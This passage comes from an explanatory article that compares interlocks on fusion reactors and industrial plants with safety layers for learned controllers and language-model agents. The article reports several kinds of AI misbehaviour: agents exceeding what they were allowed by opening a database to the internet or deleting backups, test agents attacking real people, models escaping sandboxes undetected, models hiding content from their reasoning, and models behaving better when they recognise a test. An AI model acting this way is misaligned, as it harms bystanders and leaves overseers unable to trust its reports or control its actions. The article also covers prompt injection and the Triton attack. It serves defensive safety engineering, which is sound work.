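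Even a sound model does not help if someone enters the wrong number. Schmidt writes that the LHC's protection systems have several million parameters, many of which engineers can set only after gaining experience with the machine. CERN therefore grades them by risk. Staff cannot change the most critical ones through the control system, and two people must be present to change those of intermediate risk. Regular comparisons between the database and the hardware catch values that differ, but not a value that is wrong in both.

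On ITER, one pulse schedule supplies both layers. Karkinsky and colleagues plan to combine several imperfect checks there into a more trustworthy one, but they recognise that combining them helps less if the same team or technique produced them all.

Operators are most tempted to bypass an interlock when it stops them for no good reason. The LHC has tens of thousands of interlock channels, any of which can prevent operation, and Schmidt calls this a potential nightmare during start-up with a harmless beam. He advises designers to plan for bypasses from the start rather than leave them to an operator's discretion. IEC 61511 requires a key or password for each bypass switch. It also warns that the control system becomes safety-related if operators use it to select bypasses and send them to the protection system.

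A forgotten bypass soon causes more downtime than hardware faults do in a reliable interlock. An interlock that fails once in 1,000 demands is unavailable for the equivalent of about nine hours a year. Leaving it bypassed for one nine-hour shift doubles that time, and leaving it bypassed for a month multiplies it by about 80.

### The Triton attack

Attackers look for the connections that reliability calculations leave out. In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to install malicious code, now known as Triton. The controllers were separate from the plant's ordinary control system, and each had three processors that voted on every decision. But the intruders had gained remote access to the workstation that engineers used to program the controllers. Each controller had a physical key switch to block reprogramming, but staff had left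 it in the position that allowed changes.

According to FireEye, the security company that investigated, the controllers went into their safe state when their processors detected that their copies of the program no longer matched. This shut down the plant and exposed the intrusion, although the controllers had not detected the attack itself. The plant escaped harm partly because the attackers made a mistake. If they had loaded the same working code into all three processors, the vote would have been unanimous.

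An attacker who controlled both systems could push the process into danger and stop the protection from responding. The β calculation does not cover this, because β describes accidents, while an attacker deliberately looks for a way to make both layers fail at once. One practical defence in IEC 61511 is to disconnect programming panels during normal operation. The plant's key switch would have served much the same purpose if it had been in the other position.

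ITER's configuration system has a role similar to the plant's workstation. Karkinsky and colleagues classify it as a tool whose output can become part of the program an interlock runs, so they have to analyse how it might fail. An intruder inside the configuration system could produce a correct hash for harmful settings.

### Controllers that learn to rely on protection

With conventional controllers, the demand rate (how often the safety layer has to act) depends mostly on how engineers tune them and how often something breaks. A learned controller that trains with the safety layer running can also learn to trigger it regularly.

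Suppose a filter replaces every unsafe command u_L with the nearest permitted command u, and the reward depends only on what happens to the plasma. All unsafe commands that the filter replaces with the same u then earn the same reward. The reward therefore doesn't penalize a command far beyond the limit more than one just over it, and it gives the training algorithm no incentive to learn the safe command.

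In the earlier plasma example, the stricter filter requires an inward command of at least 69 per cent when the displacement is 80 per cent of U/γ. A network that proposes exactly this command and one that proposes full power outwards would do equally well in training. If the filter then failed, the first network could keep the plasma within the 90 per cent boundary by itself, but the second would push a TCV plasma out of the recoverable set in less than 0.1 milliseconds. Because the second network would have needed the filter in every cycle, any failure of the filter would lead almost immediately to a loss of control.

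Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues noted in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018) that if the learner receives the ordinary reward after the shield corrects it, unsafe choices can become part of its best strategy, and the shield then has to stay on after training. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues tested whether networks come to depend on a safety layer. They trained networks on a pendulum and on simulated spacecraft docking, with several kinds of safety layer, and then ran them with the layer removed. Some, but not all, had become dependent on it. Dependence was more common with algorithms that learn only from the network's current behaviour than with those that reuse older experience.

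The most direct remedy is to charge the network for each correction:

reward = task reward − c(u_L − u)²

The penalty grows with the size of the correction, so training now pushes unsafe proposals back towards the permitted range. If the constant c is too small, the network may still make unsafe proposals when they improve performance enough to outweigh the penalty. If c is too large, the network may stay far from the limits and lose much of its advantage. The penalty also rewards any way of avoiding corrections, so a network could learn to steer into states where the monitor underestimates the growth rate and therefore does not intervene.

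Another option is to train without the safety layer, which is harmless in a simulator. Most teams with learned tokamak controllers have trained in simulators, and none of them describes training with a filter, so there is no evidence yet from tokamaks of this kind of dependence. But a network that has never encountered the filter may respond badly to it. Near the boundary, the network can repeatedly push outwards while the filter pushes back. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) reports that including the filter in training could improve performance in experiments with a small drone. Designers could try switching the filter off at random in some simulated episodes, so that the network learns to work with it but not to depend on it.

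A trip affects learning differently because it ends the episode. The network loses its remaining rewards if it is rewarded at every step, but if it is penalized at every step, a trip can be a way to avoid further penalties. With a penalty of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted penalties total at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, however long the episode runs. The network then benefits from causing a trip if the penalty for tripping is smaller than the discounted penalties it avoids. Degrave and colleagues attached a large negative reward to ending an episode, which removes this incentive if it is large enough.

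Whichever method a team uses, it can test for dependence before the network controls the machine by running the same simulated pulses three times: with the safety layer on, with it off, and with it only recording what it would have done. The difference between the first two runs shows how much the network relies on the layer, and the recording gives an estimate of the demand rate. The team needs to update that estimate from real pulses and after every retraining, since a new network may behave quite differently near the limits from the one it replaces.

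## Where deployed AI differs from a plasma

The safety layers that worked on aircraft, cooling plants and robots monitored a physical quantity, such as height, temperature or distance. Much of the AI now in use acts through software instead. A language-model agent is a text-generating model connected to other programs. Some of its output consists of tool calls, which are requests to run a command, change a file, send a message or make a payment. A tool call is the counterpart of a coil command, and a non-learned safety layer can check it before it is executed.

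Developers need such checks because they cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended, according to Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. How much a check can promise depends on properties that a tokamak has and an agent has only in part:

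| Property | Tokamak | Where an agent has it | Where an agent lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable state | Plasma position, coil currents | Money spent, files changed, data sent | Purpose of an action, truth of a message |
| Limits in physical terms | 12,500 A in an EAST coil | Payment caps, database permissions | Harm carried by the meaning of text or code |
| Few actuators | 18 shaping coils on DIII-D | A few tools with fixed fields | A command line or web browser |
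| Known stopping action | Disruption mitigation, coil discharge | Refusing further model output | Messages already sent, half-finished changes |
| Short pulses | At most 3,000 s on ITER | Sessions with a time limit | Services that run continuously |
| No recognition of tests | Always | Caps, permissions and other fixed rules | The model itself |

### Measuring what an agent is doing

An interlock can protect a coil with a single current measurement. Ordinary software can measure an agent's spending, file changes and network traffic just as directly, without relying on the model, but these measurements don't show what the agent is trying to achieve.

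Developers can also record every number inside the network while it runs, which is far more than anyone can measure in a plasma. But they have no equivalent of the Grad-Shafranov equation to turn those numbers into a reliable prediction of what the model will do. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

A common way to monitor an AI agent is to have a second language model read the agent's actions and its reasoning, the text in which it plans them. The reasoning is informative, but relying on it means relying on text written by the agent being checked. A tokamak would have the same weakness if its interlock relied on a position measurement supplied by the plasma controller.

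AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, gives some of the figures. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for models tested earlier. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result does not show how often models do this in ordinary use.

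*Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) concludes that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what the models can do. Direct measurements of money, files and traffic avoid this problem, but they can be used to enforce limits only on those three things.

### Payment caps and permissions

A payment cap is the closest thing an agent has to a current limit. If the payment service checks the remaining balance before each payment and deducts the amount in the same step, an agent with a £500 cap can never spend more than that, and guaranteeing this doesn't require a model of the agent or the world.

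A spending cap is weaker if the service adds up payments only after they are made and then orders a stop. An agent that spends at a rate r can overshoot the cap by rτ, where τ is the time the stop takes, just as a coil current overshoots its threshold. At two £50 payments a second and a delay of 35 seconds, the overshoot is £3,500.

Large services can check limits in real time. ZenML's *Real-Time Access Control and Credit System for High-Scale LLM Products* describes a system that OpenAI built for its coding and video products, combining rate limits with prepaid credit. The system approves or rejects each request as it arrives, and deducts credit only once if the software accidentally repeats a request. It limits customers' use of the products, but a cap on an agent's purchases could work the same way.

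Permissions are similarly exact. If an agent's database account can read a table but not change it, the database will refuse every change. OpenAI advises developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to review each proposed tool call against the approved scope before it runs. The software should deny unauthorised actions, hold ambiguous or high-risk ones for human approval, and refuse everything if the review is unavailable. OpenAI also recommends separate limits on files and network access, which would still apply if the review were wrong.

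### Harm that permissions miss

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes two failures that ordinary permissions would allow. In one, an agent trying to fix a database connection that keeps timing out concludes that the firewall is to blame and opens the database to the whole internet. The agent has permission to manage the firewall, and its request is correctly written. In the other, an agent trying to free disk space finds a folder of backups labelled "active", misreads the label, and deletes the only copies that could be used to restore the database.

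Engineers could prevent both failures with explicit rules once they had thought of the rules. A rule can forbid any database from accepting connections from the public internet, and a storage system can refuse to delete a backup before a set date. These are limits on the state of the software, much like a limit on coil current. The Simplex layer on the simulated car that skipped its checkpoints lacked such a rule.

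Other harms are much harder to express as a rule. A fraudulent emailed invoice can have the same length, format and destination as an honest one, and so can a few lines of code with or without a deliberate flaw. Whether the text does harm depends on what it means and who acts on it. A filter could stop fraudulent invoices by blocking every invoice, but it would also block the honest ones.

In He and Yu's design, several language models review each proposed change. The reviewers can read the relevant data but not alter anything. Each takes a different role, such as security auditor or database administrator, and signs its vote. Before the change goes ahead, a separate gate that does not use a language model checks the signatures and whether the votes meet the voting rule. In tests based on 500 infrastructure scenarios, a single reviewer approved 18.5 per cent of unsafe changes, while the panel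 approved 0.3 per cent.

The panel added a median of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds per change, depending on the risk. That adds about 5 to 14 minutes to a task with 200 changes, a delay that is acceptable for much office work but far too long for a plasma.

A failure rate of 0.3 per cent would fall within the range for SIL 2, but the comparison overstates the panel's reliability. He and Yu left ambiguous scenarios out of their safety results, and reviewers are presumably most likely to go wrong on those. The reviewers are also learned, so the gate is the only non-learned safety layer, and it can confirm that the reviewers voted but not that they were right.

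Reviewers can also make the same mistake. If each of two reviewers approves an unsafe change with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, both approve it with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each reviewer approves 18.5 per cent of unsafe changes, two independent reviewers would both approve 3.4 per cent of them. If the reviewers' decisions have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 11 per cent, and at a correlation of 1 the second reviewer adds nothing. He and Yu therefore require reviewers built on different models. When two reviewers share a model family and there is no better evidence of their correlation, the system assumes a high value, up to 1.

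### Narrowing what an agent can do

Tokamak engineers can list every actuator and the range of each command. Nobody can write such a list for an agent with a command line, because one line of text can combine many operations and start programs that perform others. Designers can make the list possible again by removing the command line. He and Yu's agents fill in a contract instead, which names the resources to change, the operations to perform (such as restarting a server) and the conditions that must still hold afterwards. A program can check this contract far more easily than free text.

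A checked interface can also protect an agent from instructions hidden in the material it reads, an attack called prompt injection. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes one such interface, CaMeL. A model turns the user's request into a short program before it reads any outside material. An ordinary interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and applies explicit rules before every tool call. Text in an email can supply a value, such as a date, but cannot add a step to the program.

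With this protection, the agent completed 77 per cent of tasks on a benchmark that simulates work such as handling email and bank payments, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected agent. The protection allowed its designers to prove that hidden instructions would not change the sequence of actions. The proof does not cover a harmful request from the user or false information in an email.

Asking a person to approve each action creates a different problem because, as He and Yu point out, someone who reviews dozens of harmless requests an hour starts to approve them carelessly.

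### Sandboxes and network isolation

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. Network isolation is the strictest of these limits and the easiest to state in physical terms, because a computer with no connection to the internet cannot send anything there. OpenAI moved the training and evaluation of its strongest models into offline environments in 2026, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

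Isolation works only if someone has set it up correctly. Anthropic reports four incidents in which its Claude models had access to the open internet during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The same outside partner had built all four tests, so the incidents look like a common-cause failure in how the tests were prepared. To look for other cases, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and no other case as serious turned up.

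AISI's incident was different because the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. The tests measured hacking ability, and a real attacker would have been online. In a few runs, the agents acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest tests, then tightened its internet controls, began monitoring runs live and redesigned the tests. AISI reported the incident in August and could resume most of its work only around the end of September. Isolating the agents would have prevented the harm but made the tests less realistic.

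AISI has also measured how well a sandbox and a monitor work together by telling models to try to leave simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 per cent of episodes. When it tried to leave the weakest sandbox, it got out without triggering an alarm in 45 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. If the refusal rate was the same for that sandbox, about 16 per cent of all episodes there ended in an undetected exit.

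The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the figure does not describe the released product. The monitor caught nearly all the exits that required the most complicated actions. Besides blocking most routes out, a strong sandbox therefore makes the remaining ones easier to detect.

### Halt orders

Many AI systems are much easier to stop than a tokamak. A research job that stops early loses computing time, but engineers can usually restart it. Because a false trip does little harm, even a small suspicion of failure justifies stopping. If a missed failure would do 1,000 times as much harm as a needless stop, the system should stop once the probability of failure reaches about 0.1 per cent.

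The stop still has to work. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026), a French news report, mentions an alert at OpenAI that did not lead to the expected stop. In November 2026 the company announced a central system for tracking and stopping the models it runs for research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers the company's safeguards from training to public release.

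凤凰网科技's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how a stop works:

1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in the job. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job directly.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
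4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions, and OpenAI wants to remove it. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. ITER's current loops follow the same principle. A fault in Control Room could therefore interrupt every research job connected to it, although that would do far less damage than an unnecessary coil discharge.

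If each action took as long as He and Yu's review, an agent could complete between 8 and 24 actions in the 35 seconds before the stop took effect. Without a review, many commands finish in a fraction of a second. A connection of one gigabit per second can carry more than 4 gigabytes in 35 seconds, and one command can delete a folder of backups. A halt order can end harm that builds up over minutes or hours, but only a check before the action can prevent harm from a single irreversible action.

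The decision to stop can take much longer than the stop itself. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and a run stops if staff cannot clear the flag in that time. The 35-second stop would then make up about 2 per cent of the total time. ITER's quench protection has the same imbalance. OpenAI's monitoring also has a computing overhead of 20 per cent, which is high for a protection layer.

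Blocking further output stops the model, but a program that the agent started earlier may keep running, so a complete stop also has to shut down the environment around the agent. Databases can prevent half-finished changes by grouping them into a transaction that takes effect either as a whole or not at all, but nobody can undo a sent email or a leaked file this way. An agent that runs a service for other people may need a graded shutdown, as a tokamak does, so that another system or a person can take over first.

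Control Room covers research jobs. OpenAI withdraws models from its public services through separate arrangements, so the 35-second figure does not apply to a customer's agent. A developer also cannot halt a model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own computers.

### Long runs and many copies

A tokamak pulse ends by itself, and engineers can examine the machine and correct its settings before the next one. Agents increasingly carry out long, multi-step tasks, and some services never stop. During a long run, an agent may act on old measurements after the system has changed, which He and Yu list among the typical failures of agents.

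Designers can divide an agent's work into shorter sessions, each starting in a fresh environment with a new spending allowance and permissions that expire. A scheme by He and Yu ties every approval to a counter that increases as the infrastructure changes, so an approval applies only to the state the reviewers examined. The drawback is some repeated work, because the agent has to gather its information again.

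The number of sessions matters as well as their length. If the protection fails in a harmful way with probability q per session, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in N sessions is

1 − (1 − q)^N

With q = 1 in 10,000, a tokamak that runs 1,000 pulses a year has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one failure a year. A popular agent could run 10,000 sessions in a day, which at the same q gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure a day. Because every session runs the same model, a weakness that appears in one can appear in thousands at once. A safety layer good enough for a single machine may therefore be far from good enough for a widely used product.

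### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a plasma, a language model may behave differently during a test, because the text it receives can reveal that it is being tested. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI reported in December 2026 that in 96 per cent of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

This weakens proof by testing because the usual statistics assume the tests resemble real use. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.3 per cent. Suppose the model behaves better whenever it detects signs of a test, and it does so in 96 per cent of tests. Only 40 tests then measure its ordinary behaviour, and the bound rises to 7.5 per cent. Running more tests of the same kind helps very little. Even the 40 may be unrepresentative, since the model might miss those signs mainly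 in simple tasks.

This is a worst case, because a model can consider whether it is being tested without believing that it is, or believe it and behave no differently. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a more relevant figure from Anthropic's report on the model. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, signals inside the network linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32 and 36 per cent. cheema complains that the report gives little indication of whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

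*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured such an effect. peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent after peralice added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate hardly changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. If real use resembles the task without that line, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised as a test would underestimate the problem by a factor of about five. The experiment used a single artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

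The opposite mistake can be worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined the AISI incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people outside the test. When they simulated the situation, the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. They therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

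More realistic tests are one remedy. AISI built a test environment that imitates a coding agent working inside an AI company, and models suspected a test much less often there than in the standard version of the tool it was based on. Testers may have to keep improving such environments as models get better at recognising them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release is still necessary but cannot be the main means of control, and recommends gradual release and monitoring during use.

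Tests of a non-learned layer do not have this problem. An engineer can check a payment cap by sending the payment service a request above the limit, without involving the model. A cap that refuses such requests in the test will refuse them in use, as long as nobody changes the configuration in between.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of assurance from single limits to everything an AI system does. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose doing this with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

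This resembles the proofs for Simplex controllers, where the plasma equation was the world model and the distance to the wall was the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues want to apply the approach to much more capable systems in more complicated surroundings. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work in this direction since 2024 through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. Under the original plan, AI would help experts write mathematical models of particular fields and produce solutions with proofs that people could check.

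The case for the approach is that testing cannot establish the very low failure rates that other dangerous industries demand, and it is even less adequate if models recognise tests. A proof also covers situations that no tester thought of, as long as the world model includes them. The AI that finds the solution does not have to be trustworthy, because a much simpler program can check the proof.

Grosvenor and colleagues argue for a similar division of authority, in which learned models propose actions, and explicit rules and validated physics determine which are carried out. Their company's system sets up simulations of air flow around aircraft. In 100 attempts on unfamiliar shapes, it raised the share of usable simulations from less than 1 per cent to 74 per cent. It also estimates the risk of collisions between objects in orbit. Engineers have tested the equations in both fields for decades,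 so an adequate world model already exists. The results support the approach in such fields, but not for an agent that reads email.

The main objection is that nobody has an adequate world model or definition of harm for most of what language-model agents do. A world model for an agent that writes to people would have to predict what those people will believe and how they will respond. The definition of harm would have to distinguish mathematically between persuasion and manipulation, and between a useful security tool and a weapon.

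A short calculation shows why the world model matters so much. Suppose a proof limits the probability of harm to ε as long as the world model holds, and the world departs from the model with probability δ. Then

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ

Better proofs reduce ε but leave δ unchanged. If ε is one in a billion and δ is 1 per cent, the overall bound on the probability of failure is about 1 per cent. Only evidence about the real world can establish δ. The proof for Jäger and colleagues' robot held in simulation but not on real ground, so δ was large in that case.

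Zheng and colleagues favour explicit world models but accept much of this objection. They want large general-purpose networks to help build these models, but not to control the machine directly. They acknowledge that sensor noise and unfamiliar conditions still affect the model, and that the link between observations and concepts is often incomplete in open environments. They therefore want each component to come with a specification of the conditions under which its output is reliable. When those conditions fail, a safety layer could switch to a fallback controller, if one exists and the system is still in its recoverable set.

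AI companies make a weaker commitment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documents before a company continues training its most advanced models by reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI treats safety cases as a long-term aim and doubts they can easily match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour.

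Supporters of guaranteed safety can reply that a world model may be incomplete as long as it is conservative enough to cover what could happen, and that it can be limited to one field, such as an electricity grid. This is a good answer for systems whose outputs are physical settings. But for a general-purpose agent, a model conservative enough to cover every reader's response would rule out nearly every message.

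The same mathematics can be used more modestly, to prove properties of the guards. The guards are software with a written specification, so engineers can determine whether a payment service can exceed its cap, or whether a sandbox can open a network connection, without predicting how people will behave. The proof could still take considerable effort, as it did for ITER's interlock chips, and it would cover only the money and the connections, not what the agent writes to the people it is allowed to contact.
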